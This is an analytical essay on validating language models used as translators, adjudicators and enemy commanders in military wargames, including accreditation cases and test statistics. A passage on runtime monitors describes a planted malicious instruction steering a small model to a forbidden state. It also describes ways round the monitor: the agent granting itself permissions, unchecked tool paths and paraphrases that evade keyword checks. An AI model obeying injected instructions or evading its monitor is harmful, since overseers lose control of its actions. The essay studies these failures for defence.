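An experiment could separate the two by giving the model the same facts, goals and options in two styles. One version would have turn numbers and Red and Blue sides, while the other would look like dated staff papers. With ten paraphrases of each version, each run ten times, and the run-to-run variance of 0.16 used earlier, the organisers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference in escalation, provided the wording effects were the same in both styles. They should also ask separate copies of the model whether each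 version looks like a game. If both do, finding no difference in escalation would show only that the staff papers weren't convincing.

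## Does a validated simulation stay valid when a language model is placed inside it?

APL relies on AFSIM, a combat simulation, to contain its chatbot's mistakes. Breaking Defense reports that AFSIM "will reject any nonsensical inputs" from the chatbot. Andrew Mara said this "forces the AI to only do things that follow the laws of physics", so it can't, for example, land 16 aircraft on the moon.

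This is a safeguard that a chatbot inventing its own combat results would lack. But a moon landing is an easy mistake to catch. Most translation errors would be less obvious, and AFSIM would accept many of them.

### What AFSIM can reject

An input is malformed if the program can't read it, such as the word "dusk" in a field that needs a clock time. It is physically impossible if it calls for something no real aircraft could do, such as flying a fighter 2,000 km in ten minutes. It is unintended if the commander meant something else.

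Suppose an order sends two fighters to cover the tanker until dusk, but there are two tankers and the translator picks the wrong one. AFSIM can still read every value and the fighters can still fly the mission, so it will simulate a different order from the one given.

A host simulation can at most catch malformed inputs and, where it models the relevant physics, impossible ones. It may also accept an impossible order and let it fail later. If the fighters have enough fuel to reach the tanker but not to stay until dusk, they may run out of fuel in the simulated battle. An analyst could easily mistake that for a weakness in the commander's plan.

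Some unintended inputs arise because a word has several meanings. *Composability* (Davis, 2006), an appendix to a National Research Council report, gives the example of "force ratio", which can refer to a whole theatre of war or to a single small fight. Suppose a commander wants to attack only with a three-to-one advantage, and has 30,000 troops against 10,000 in the theatre but 1,000 against 1,000 at the river crossing where the attack would take place. A translator that enters the theatre ratio, which is a valid force ratio but not the one the commander meant, will launch an attack at even odds.

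### How small error rates add up

Suppose a scenario has 40 fields and the translator fills in each one correctly 97% of the time (an invented figure). If errors are independent, the chance that a scenario contains no errors is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

If automatic checks catch and correct 60% of the errors, the error rate per field falls from 3% to 1.2%. The share of scenarios with no errors rises to 0.988⁴⁰, or about 62%. The other 38% contain at least one error that passed every check. For 95% of scenarios to be free of errors, the checks would have to catch and correct about 96% of errors. If the 40% of errors that the checks miss are all unintended inputs, better physics checks won't help.

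Real errors probably cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect several fields. Suppose the 40 fields form ten groups of four, and the translator gets each group either all right or all wrong. With the same 97% accuracy, about 74% of scenarios would have no errors before any checks. But a faulty scenario would have 4.6 wrong fields on average, compared with 1.7 if errors were independent. The wrong fields would also be consistent with each other. A reviewer might see a route, altitude and departure time that all suited the wrong tanker, which is harder to spot than one odd number.

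Some of these errors, such as a wrong call sign, would be harmless. A validator therefore needs to know which fields affect the result as well as how often the translator gets them wrong.

### Valid parts can make an invalid whole

Even an accurate translator and a validated combat simulation may not work properly together. Simulation researchers study this problem as composability, the ability to assemble components in different combinations for different purposes. Weisel (2004), in *Models, Composability, and Validity*, calls components syntactically composable if they can be connected and semantically composable if the combination is meaningful. If AFSIM can read the files a translator writes, that shows only syntactic composability.

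In *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems*, Petty summarises a 2003 proof by Weisel, Mielke and Petty that nobody can assume separately valid models will be valid when combined, except in trivial cases. Katherine Morse of APL described this result on a mailing list as the "provable impossibility of asserting the validity of the composition" (Morse, 2021, *Credibility "for EACH USE"*). Read literally, that goes further than the proof as Petty describes it. Validators can still test the whole, even though they can't infer its validity from that of its parts.

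A formula from a real simulator shows how two good models can give a bad answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tested AI-written plans for air attacks in a simulator that calculates a weapon's chance of hitting a target at distance d as:

p = p₀ × (α + β(1 − d/R))

Here p₀ is the weapon's basic hit probability, R is its maximum range, and α and β are constants that add up to one. Beyond R, the hit probability is zero. Suppose p₀ is 0.8, R is 100 km, α and β are both 0.5, and the real weapon behaves exactly like this. Suppose also that a second model estimates aircraft positions to within 2 km, which is accurate enough for its purpose, planning routes.

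| True distance | True chance of a hit | Estimated distance | Calculated chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 60% | 52 km | 59% |
| 99 km | 40% | 101 km | 0% |

Both models meet their own requirements. The combination works well in the middle of the weapon's range, but at the edge it treats an aircraft with a 40% chance of being hit as safe. A player who tries to stay just out of range will send many aircraft to that distance.

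The parts can also interpret the same data differently. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found an example in their own software, which controls what an AI agent may do when it plans medical evacuations. To check whether casualty records could be shared with a partner, one part searched for the permission by the partner's name and another by the security domain of the partner's computers. Either method would have worked alone, but together they blocked all 33 legitimate requests of one type in a randomly generated test. The hand-written tests had missed the fault because the relevant one included no permission, so both lookups correctly found nothing.

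Petty proposes validating the components and then the complete system, as software engineers do. He also suggests estimating each component's error and calculating how the errors accumulate. But when the complete system fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether the fault is in one of the components or in the connection between them.

*Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* describes a way to automate part of this work. Modellers write down how each model should behave and under what conditions, and software generates experiments to check whether the combined model still behaves that way. The demonstration used simple models of predators and prey. For AFSIM, validators might specify that escorts stay within a certain distance of their tanker and land with fuel in reserve, then repeat those checks with the translator writing the orders.

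### A model player can leave the tested conditions

A language model that plays a commander can make a simulation less trustworthy, even without any translation error, by taking it into conditions that nobody validated it for. Petty gives an example from finance. Before the 2007 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies widely used a formula for pricing bundles of debt without fully understanding its limits, and it failed when markets behaved in ways its users hadn't expected.

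Validators may have tested a combat simulation only with orders that human players give, such as having fighters escort tankers at normal altitudes. A language model might send the tanker ahead as a decoy, and the simulation would still produce a result, even though validators had not tested that case.

Suppose 1% of a human player's orders and 5% of a language model's orders lead outside the tested conditions. Over 20 independent orders, the chance of this happening at least once is 18% for the human and 64% for the model.

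The problem gets worse if the player can try its moves in the simulation before choosing, as APL intends, because it will tend to choose plans whose chances of success the simulation overestimates. Suppose the player tests 20 equally good plans, and the simulation's estimate of each plan's chance of success is typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. On average, the plan that looks best will look about 9 points better than it is. With 200 plans, the gap grows to about 14 points.

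Validators can record the tested range of conditions and have the software flag any game that goes outside it. They can also look for problems in advance. Petty suggests an automated search that builds new test cases from earlier ones that produced unexpected behaviour.

### An adjudicator's errors carry into later turns

When a language model acts as adjudicator, each turn starts from the previous ruling. Suppose Red and Blue each have 1,000 troops, and each side's losses every turn equal a tenth of the other side's troops. After one turn both should have 900, but the adjudicator wrongly removes another 20 from Blue. It makes no more mistakes. After ten turns both sides should have about 349 troops, but Red has 368 and Blue has 321, so Red's lead has grown from 2% to 15%.

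A small bias in every ruling distorts the outcome more. If Blue should keep 90% of its force each turn and the adjudicator always lets it keep 94.5%, no single ruling would look unreasonable, but Blue would end ten turns with 57% of its original force instead of 35%.

The lowest rerun figure in Epstein's study was 2.9% of outcomes changed. At that rate, if changes are independent, about 71% of games with 42 actions, the average in the study, would contain at least one changed outcome. Epstein's judges ruled on recorded actions, so the players couldn't respond to the changes. In a live game, a Blue team that wrongly hears that its carrier has sunk may withdraw the rest of the fleet, and correcting the record two turns later won't undo that decision.

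Small errors grow in weather forecasts too, and Petty cites an estimate that even perfect models could predict only about two weeks ahead. Forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting points and study the spread of results. Wargamers could do this with AI players by replaying a game from each disputed ruling. With human players, a more practical safeguard is to have an umpire check both sides' forces before each turn begins.

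Translation errors carry forward in the same way, even when AFSIM decides the combat results. If a faulty order sends two fighters to the wrong tanker, they begin the next turn in the wrong place.

### What each defence catches

Developers can add checks between the language model and the host simulation, and each check deals with different errors.

| Defence | Malformed inputs | Impossible inputs | Unintended inputs |
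|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted action format | Prevents most | Prevents a few | Can create new ones |
| Fixed rules with automatic repair | Catches most | Catches those the rules cover | Misses them |
| Reading the order back | Little help | Catches those the user recognises | Catches those the user notices |
| Testing each action on a copy | Little help | Catches those the rules cover | Catches only breaches of rules written in advance |
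| Simulated opponent | Little help | Exposes some plans that can't work | Misses them |

### Restricted formats and automatic repair

IFPV combines a restricted format with fixed rules. A group of AI agents looks for routes, estimates the likely success and losses on each, and writes a coordinated plan. The plan can contain only timed basic actions, such as flying to a point, launching a weapon or escorting another aircraft. A program then checks the plan's resources, timing and logic. If the plan breaks a rule, the program reports which one to the planner, which rewrites the plan.

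Plans from the full system succeeded 86% of the time against a simple opponent, compared with 72% for plans that a single language model wrote in one step. Huang and colleagues removed each of the three planning agents, one at a time, to see what it contributed. They didn't remove the rule checker on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from catching invalid plans.

A restricted format can also distort an order. Suppose a commander says to shadow a frigate but back off if the frigate locks its radar on, and the format allows only "escort", "attack" and "withdraw". A translator that has to pick one will produce a well-formed order that the commander didn't give. The translator should be able to flag that no option fits and prompt for instructions.

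### Reading the order back

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch misunderstandings. A simulation can similarly show the user the interpreted order before running it. If the screen displays "Two fighters leave the northern base at 14:10, join the second tanker at 8,000 metres and stay until 18:42," a planner who meant the first tanker has a chance to notice the mistake.

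An ordinary program should write this text directly from the values in the simulation's fields. A language model that summarises its own work may repeat what the user typed instead of the values it entered.

This is the only defence here that compares the input with what the commander has in mind. In the 40-field example, if users corrected two-thirds of the errors that had passed the automatic checks, the share of scenarios with no error would rise from 62% to about 85%. That assumes they read carefully, and few people will study 40 values every turn, so the display should highlight the values that the model filled in without the user specifying them.

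Users also have to understand what they are reading to catch errors. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* page, "even novice users" can explore courses of action with the tool. A novice could recognise the wrong tanker but probably not the wrong radar setting. No published trial seems to have measured how many errors wargame players catch this way, but developers could do so by planting errors and counting how many the players notice.

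### Testing each action on a copy

Kekatos and colleagues built a monitor that copies the simulated world, applies the AI agent's proposed action to the copy, and checks the result against written rules. The monitor carries out the action in the main simulation only if the rules allow it. The checks take about five millionths of a second per action, not counting the time the language model needs.

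Checking the resulting state helps because actions that are each permitted can together amount to a violation. In one example, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the load and sends the aircraft on its way. The cargo field still contains a valid entry, and only the free-text description mentions ammunition. The monitor has to combine that description with the aircraft's position and the earlier grant of the marking to stop the flight.

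The main experiment used a scripted planner that didn't know the rules. Without the monitor, the planner delivered a casualty record in all 400 episodes but broke the rules in 77% of them. With the monitor, it never broke the rules and completed 85% of its deliveries. In the other 60 episodes, no permitted destination was reachable, so abandoning the delivery was correct.

A smaller experiment planted a malicious instruction in the input of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. The model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. Twelve episodes are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 24% with the monitor. The monitor also blocked an average of 4.6 actions per episode without a malicious instruction, so it could slow down an ordinary exercise considerably.

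Kekatos and colleagues also attacked their own monitor and found ways around it. Three of the agent's tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself permissions. The researchers fixed both faults. A wargame could have a weakness like the first if its monitor checks only orders but a model can also move a ship by editing the scenario file. The researchers' monitor checks free text for words from a fixed list, so a paraphrase can evade it.

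The monitor enforces only the intentions that somebody has written as rules, such as keeping casualty records away from certain partners. If the commander wants casualties sent to one permitted hospital and the agent chooses another, the monitor will allow it. Developers could add physical checks by running the copy an hour ahead to see whether the fighters run out of fuel. If the simulation is stochastic, they would need several copies.

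### Testing whole plans against a simulated enemy

IFPV's last step is to run each complete plan against an opponent that reacts to it. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to predict where the attacking aircraft will go, and the opponent uses the model's predictions to direct the air defences. The attackers can't change their plan during the run, so the result reflects the plan alone.

The paper scores an opponent by how many plans it defeats. Across the eight comparisons in the results, plans failed about 66% of the time against the simple opponent and 72% against the trained one, a much smaller increase than the 31.8% reported in the abstract.

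An untrained language model made a poor opponent. Huang and colleagues used GLM-5, a general-purpose model, as the opponent in six of the comparisons, and in five of them plans succeeded more often against it than against the simple opponent. In one easy scenario, plans by another model succeeded 7% of the time against the simple opponent, 4% against the trained one and 67% against GLM-5. Every GLM-5 success rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each may come from only about 15 runs, but the gap in that scenario is too large to be due to chance. A staff that tested its plans against an ordinary chatbot could approve a very bad one.

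But defeating more plans doesn't make an opponent realistic. An opponent that won every time would get a perfect score and be useless for telling good plans from bad. Huang and colleagues also had human experts rank seven plans without running them. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two. This is mildly reassuring about the simulation, but it also suggests that the simulation added little in this case.

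Each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the simulator is two-dimensional, so a plan that works there could still fly a bomber into a hillside. A plan counts as a success if it destroys the enemy's command centre, even if a commander had asked for the air defences to be disabled and the command centre left standing.

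## What could an accreditation case for a generative module contain?

Read-backs, rule checkers and simulated opponents reduce the errors that reach a host simulation, but some will get through. An official has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable for a particular use and record reasons that others can check. The US rules don't cover how to do this for a language model, but researchers have proposed most parts of a method.

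### Sorting uses by risk

In the April 2025 Defense One article *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND proposed sorting uses of AI by whether researchers already understand the topic fairly well and whether the game uses an existing method or a new one.

| | Existing game method | New game method |
|---|---|---|
| Well-studied topic | Relatively sound, for example running many variations on established results | Relatively sound, for example brainstorming new rules or materials |
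| Poorly understood topic | Risky | Riskiest |

Worman and Rooney accept the uses in the top row because designers can cross-check the results. But they count nuclear escalation as well studied, which shows a weakness in the scheme. Strategists have written about it for decades, but no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so a designer can compare a game's result only with theories, not with real outcomes. For accreditation, whether a topic has a usable referent matters more than the size of its literature.

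They also distinguish between what players did and why they did it. AI tools can help analyse the moves in a game about a familiar topic, but a game with AI players may mislead anyone studying why people make certain choices. They worry most about a model that impersonates an enemy decision-maker, because even an expert human red cell differs from the real enemy, and a machine's imitation adds further differences.

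*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) sets a stricter rule for open-ended wargames. Under this rule, no such game that includes a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Until a game has one, Matlin would use it only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions.

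Matlin lists five ways the games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. Earlier experiments seem to show at least one of these failures. In Lamparth and colleagues' work, pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices, which looks like role collapse.

Worman and Rooney's cross-checks could supply evidence for Matlin's safety case, which will be hard to write where no cross-check is possible.

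### Claims, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with much the same parts as NATO's methodology: claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The paper reviews 240 testing practices, mostly from US, British and NATO documents, and concludes that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and may use tools and keep a memory.

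The argument can fail even when the evidence is accurate. For a translator, the claim might be that fewer than one order in 100 will reach AFSIM with a serious error, and the evidence might be a test on 300 orders with no serious errors. The argument is that the test orders resemble the ones users will type. If the testers wrote full sentences and the users type "2 ftrs cover tnkr til dusk", the claim may still be false.

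*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) would have such weaknesses stated openly in the case. Its safety-case template has entries for the hazard, claims, evidence, monitoring duties and "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine a claim. Here, one defeater would be that users write in abbreviations.

Richard and colleagues sort test methods into those that testers can use now, those that exist but lack validation for AI agents, and those that nobody has developed. Testers can already run an agent repeatedly to measure how much its behaviour varies, and software can block actions that break a written rule. Language models that judge an agent's work exist but need validation themselves. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testers should therefore give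 a model that grades a simulated commander the orders without the explanations.

Testers still have no accepted way to tell whether an agent has drifted from its goal. If a simulated admiral lifts a blockade, the order looks the same whether the agent is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has drifted.

Richard and colleagues drew these conclusions from public documents and a dozen interviews, and did not test any agents. They also excluded models that answer once and keep no memory. Most of the problems they describe apply to a model that plays a commander and remembers earlier turns, but a model that translates each order without remembering earlier ones avoids many of them.

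They look to automated driving for a way to limit what a case has to prove. A developer declares an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle should work, such as certain weather, road types and speeds. Testers then sample scenarios from that domain, and their evidence supports claims only within it. Richard and colleagues warn that real military command is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy is trying to upset the plan. A wargame should be easier to describe than real command, since its designers choose the map, the forces and the rules. But the designers can't list every move that players might write, so the declaration must also cover what happens when a game leaves the domain.

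### Sargent's four activities

Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher, divides verification and validation into four activities. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used his framework to check a simulation in which language models play AI companies' strategy teams, investors and a regulator. For a language model that plays an enemy commander, the four activities might look like this:

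| Activity | What it checks | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model validation | Whether the theory behind the model is reasonable for its purpose | A written account of what drives the real commander, and tests of whether the model responds to the same things |
| Computerised model verification | Whether the software matches that theory | Proof that the role description reaches the prompt and the enemy's secrets don't |
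| Operational validation | Whether the output is accurate enough for the intended use | Comparison with decisions by people |
| Data validity | Whether the data are suitable and correct | Dated sources for every document in the prompt, and test cases the model hasn't read |

The first activity is the hardest because, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out, a language model's decision mechanism lies in weights that nobody can inspect. The paper also warns that matching overall results doesn't show that individual agents acted for realistic reasons.

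Verification is easier. Dave and colleagues built their software so that no actor's prompt could contain another actor's private information or the simulation's hidden true values. A wargame needs the same barrier, because a Red commander whose prompt listed Blue's hidden submarines would appear much more skilled than it was.

Dave and colleagues also rated each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored or stipulated, which roughly mean fitted to data, tied to outside evidence, or chosen without either. The ratings make it easy to see which assumptions have weak support. For instance, they stipulated how much each benchmark rewards each ability, and every score in the simulation depends on those numbers.

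Their most useful check was to rerun the simulation with simple written rules in place of the language models. The two versions agreed on the direction of the main result for 12 of 13 benchmarks, so the language models' reasoning probably didn't cause it. But both versions used the same scoring software, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in that software. A wargaming office could likewise replace its AI commander with a scripted one. If the same fleet does better under both commanders, the finding probably doesn't depend on the language model, though it may still depend on AFSIM's missile ranges.

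One simulation's developers had no real-world outcomes to compare its results with, and they call it "a laboratory, not a crystal ball". Sargent's scheme organises the evidence, but an office can complete all four of its activities and still have very little evidence for the third, operational validation.

### What 300 clean scenarios prove

If a module fails in a proportion p of the scenarios it could meet, its chance of getting through n independent scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 scenarios, that is:

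0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If testers see no failures in 300 scenarios, they can say with 95% confidence that the module's failure rate is below about 1%. A module that fails 1% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure, and a worse module has a smaller chance. For other large, failure-free samples, dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same upper limit on the failure rate as the exact formula.

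This test is hard to pass. A module with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would get through 300 scenarios without a failure only 55% of the time. Good modules would pass more often if testers ran more scenarios and allowed some failures. With 773 scenarios and up to three failures allowed, testers can keep the 1% limit, and the same module would pass about 93% of the time.

The testers have to choose the pass rule before they start. Suppose they plan on 300 scenarios, see one failure, and decide to continue to 473, where one failure would normally be acceptable. Continuing raises the probability of passing a module with a 1% failure rate from about 5% to 7.5%. If the developers fix the fault instead, the testers need new scenarios, because the developers have used the old ones to build the module.

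Running one scenario 300 times gives less assurance than running 300 different ones. Suppose 10% of orders involve two tankers, and a translator always mishandles those orders but gets all others right. If testers pick one order at random and run it 300 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they run 300 different, randomly chosen orders, they will almost certainly find the fault.

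The table gives the 95% limit on the failure rate after 300 runs without a failure, assuming a module either always passes or always fails a given scenario.

| Different scenarios | Runs of each | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1 | 1% |

Generative modules vary between runs, so repeating a scenario usually adds some information about the failure rate. But a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster in particular scenarios. The safe rule is to count each scenario once and use repeats only to measure variation between runs.

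Different scenarios may not be independent either. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) evaluates planning software on 50 scenarios built from 10 base seeds and five templates, such as maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. If a module passed all 50, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 5.8% if the scenarios were independent, but 45% if scenarios from the same template passed or failed together, because there would be only five independent cases.

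If a module keeps a memory, what it stores in one trial can affect the next, so testers should clear the memory between scenarios. They should also draw the scenarios at random from the module's intended use, since testing it on 300 easy orders reveals little about how it handles hard ones.

### What should reopen the case?

*Institutional Red-Teaming* requires a new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules. Read literally, this would require repeating the whole test after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose 2024 guidance on medical devices covers change-control plans that approve a limited range of modifications in advance. A translator's plan might let its owners add an airbase to the list of place names after a test on 30 orders with no failures. Such a result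 would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, so changing the model should still require the full test.

The owners can't apply these rules unless they know what changed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards, requires a log entry for every model call and a record of each run's settings. A wargaming office could add both to the official accreditation record with little extra work.

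A module can change without a change in its version number. If a simulated commander keeps notes from one game to the next, by the tenth game it is no longer the system the testers examined. The simplest solution is to wipe the notes. Where the memory is useful, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested, giving it a sample of the inputs the current system receives, and measuring how much their responses differ.

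Adding a second module should also reopen the case. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a wargame, but it fits the general rule that validators can't infer the validity of a whole system from the validity of its parts.

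Richard and colleagues consider it unresolved how much a system's behaviour can change before it needs revalidation. For a translator, a simple threshold may be enough. If analysts corrected 4% of its orders during the test, the office could repeat the test whenever they correct ten or more in a batch of 100. A batch would trigger a retest less than 1% of the time if the error rate stayed the same, and about 77% of the time if it tripled to 12%.

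This works only if the analysts keep reading. Approvals rise both when a system improves and when people stop checking, so the office should plant a few errors each month to find out which is happening. The accreditation should also have an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it.

### Illustration: a translator for analysts

This plan and the one after it are illustrations. The offices, thresholds and results in them are invented.

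| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Turning analysts' written orders into AFSIM inputs for tanker and escort missions, to compare options early in a study |
| Referent | Inputs that two experienced AFSIM analysts write separately for the same orders |
| Criteria | No serious errors, and a question to the user whenever the order leaves an important choice open |
| Tests | Comparison with the analysts' inputs, paraphrased orders, and planted errors in the read-back display |
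| Sample size | 300 real orders from 300 planning sessions, none of which the developers have seen |
| Remaining uncertainty | A serious error in up to 1% of orders, and an unknown rate for other missions |
| Re-accreditation triggers | A new model, prompt, AFSIM version or aircraft type; the correction alarm; 12 months |
| Likely decision | If it passes, accredit it for early comparisons, with an analyst approving every order |

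Deciding which errors are serious is the hardest part. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning by language models, offers a useful pattern. Experts write yes-or-no criteria, each with a citation to US joint planning doctrine. The criteria distinguish between facts that a model can extract from its instructions and those it has to combine or infer. The scoring treats critical omissions and harmful actions differently and gives no credit for fluent writing.

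When it is unclear whether a difference between the translator's inputs and the analysts' matters, the office can test it in AFSIM. Testers run both sets of inputs many times from the same random seeds. They could call the difference serious if it changes the mission's success rate by more than five percentage points.

The 1% limit is strict. If an order has 40 fields and errors are independent, it allows the translator at most one serious error in about 4,000 fields. But a translator that passes could still spoil a study. At exactly 1%, a study with 50 orders would have a 39% chance of containing at least one serious error before the analysts check anything. If they caught two-thirds of these errors, the chance would fall to about 15%. The accreditation should therefore require an analyst to write by hand the few orders that the study's main conclusion depends on.

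### Illustration: an enemy commander for a force-planning study

In the second plan, a planning office wants to know which of two fleets to buy. A language model plays the enemy admiral in a ten-turn game, and the office will rely on how often each fleet wins.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Playing Red's admiral to rank two Blue fleets for a purchasing decision |
| Referent | 40 unpublished games with human red cells, and intelligence assessments of the real navy |
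| Criteria | Red attacks early within 10 percentage points as often as the red cells do, and a scripted admiral produces the same ranking |
| Tests | Identical starting positions for the model and the red cells, ten paraphrases of the briefing, cautious and bold role descriptions, and expert review of the orders alone |
| Sample size | About 215 red-cell games needed, 40 available |
| Remaining uncertainty | A gap of about 23 points from the red cells, and an unknown gap between them and the real admiral |
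| Re-accreditation triggers | Any change to the model, prompt or documents; new intelligence on the enemy's doctrine; new types of ship |
| Likely decision | Refuse it for ranking the fleets, but allow it to suggest Red moves for analysts to examine |

If the model completed 300 scenarios without a recognisable mistake, such as giving an order to a ship that has already sunk, testers could put an upper limit on how often it makes such mistakes. That would support only part of the accreditation case, because testers can't mark an order to attack at dawn as right or wrong without knowing what the real admiral would have ordered.

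Wolfe describes an exercise in which an AI played Russia in the Arctic. It was meant to test whether the AI could follow coherent aims across several turns, combine military and other instruments, and obey limits on escalation. The office could turn each of these abilities into a criterion with a pass mark. The exercise was also meant to produce behaviour that experts would recognise as realistic, which is face validity.

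For the comparison with red cells, suppose the cells attack early in about half their games and the model's true rate is the same. To have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other, the office would need about 215 independent red-cell games, even if it knew the model's rate exactly. With 40 games, it could expect to show only that the rates are within about 23 points.

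Whether 23 points matters depends on the fleets. For example, Fleet A might win 70% of games when Red attacks early and 40% when Red waits, while Fleet B might win 50% and 60%.

| How often Red attacks early | Fleet A wins | Fleet B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 51% | 56% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |

If the model attacks early in 60% of games, the study will recommend Fleet A. But if the true rate is 23 points lower, Fleet B is better. The available evidence can't distinguish these cases, so the office shouldn't use the model to choose between the fleets.

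The office could still report that Fleet A is better if Red attacks early more than half the time. This finding doesn't require the model to predict correctly how often Red would attack early, which intelligence analysts can debate separately. The win rates would still depend on how the model plays Red after the first move, so the office should check whether the 50 percent threshold shifts when a scripted admiral or a human red cell takes over.

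### "Nobody accredits human players"

Requiring a model to go through 300 scenarios before it plays Red may seem unfair, since an office would let a colonel play Red without doing so. Panda and Reddie would reply that wargames exist to study how people think, so human players are part of what the game measures. This is a good answer for Blue's players, who are the kind of officers being studied, but a weaker one for the colonel, who is imitating a foreign admiral just as the model is.

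One difference is that colonels make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each colonel's rate of early attacks is typically 10 points too high or too low, independently of the others. The average over 20 colonels will typically be off by about 2 points. A single model with a 10-point error will still be off by 10 points however many games it plays. Colonels who attended the same staff college will share some errors, so averaging over them helps less.

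Worman and Rooney add that people are good at reading other people but often misinterpret machines. When a person plays the colonel, Blue's players may notice that he is bluffing, and the organisers can ask about it afterwards. With a model in the role, the organisers risk learning more about how people deal with machines than about the conflict.

But the objection is partly right. If a purchasing decision depends on how often Red attacks early, the habits of three colonels are weak evidence too. The study should record who the colonels were and how much the result changes when each one is left out.

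### Does testing cost more than the module saves?

Building an answer key for the translator would probably take less time than the translator saves. If two analysts each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 orders, the key takes 200 hours, and settling their disagreements might take another 30. A translator that saved a team of three people two weeks per scenario would save 240 hours on its first scenario, slightly more than the 230 spent on the key.

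The office can reuse the answer key for the next version of the model, provided the developers never see it and the model's supplier doesn't keep the orders. Replacing the model every month and writing a new key each time would occupy more than one full-time analyst. Keeping an older model for a year would take much less work.

For the enemy commander, by contrast, the office has 40 red-cell games and needs 175 more. If each takes five people two days, the extra games would take 1,750 working days, or about eight years of one person's time. The office could play the study itself 100 times with human red cells in 1,000 working days. Wolfe's report describes human red teaming as resource-intensive and hard to scale, which is true, but validating a model to replace the red cells would require more human red teaming than the study itself. Validation therefore defeats the purpose here, unless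 several studies with the same intended use can share one frozen model.

### Can the paperwork lend false authority?

A long accreditation file can make a weak module look trustworthy. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance. An official who sees "accredited" on the cover may not notice that the module was approved only for classroom use, or that its 300 test runs covered only 30 scenarios.

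One remedy is to test the approving official as well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for people who approve advanced AI systems. They would have to explain the safety argument unaided to someone who doesn't know it, predict which claims would weaken if the model changed during use, and look for an error planted in the case.

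These tests would transfer easily to a wargame. Before signing, the official could receive a version of the translator's file in which a planted error puts the limit at 1%, based on 30 scenarios with ten runs each. An official who understands the case should object that the limit is nearer 9.5%. One who misses the error should get a briefing and a different planted error before deciding.

The office can also show the limits of the accreditation on each chart from the fleet study. A chart could state the module's approved use, the expiry date, and the number of independent scenarios behind the accreditation, because the people who see it in a budget meeting will rarely have read the file.
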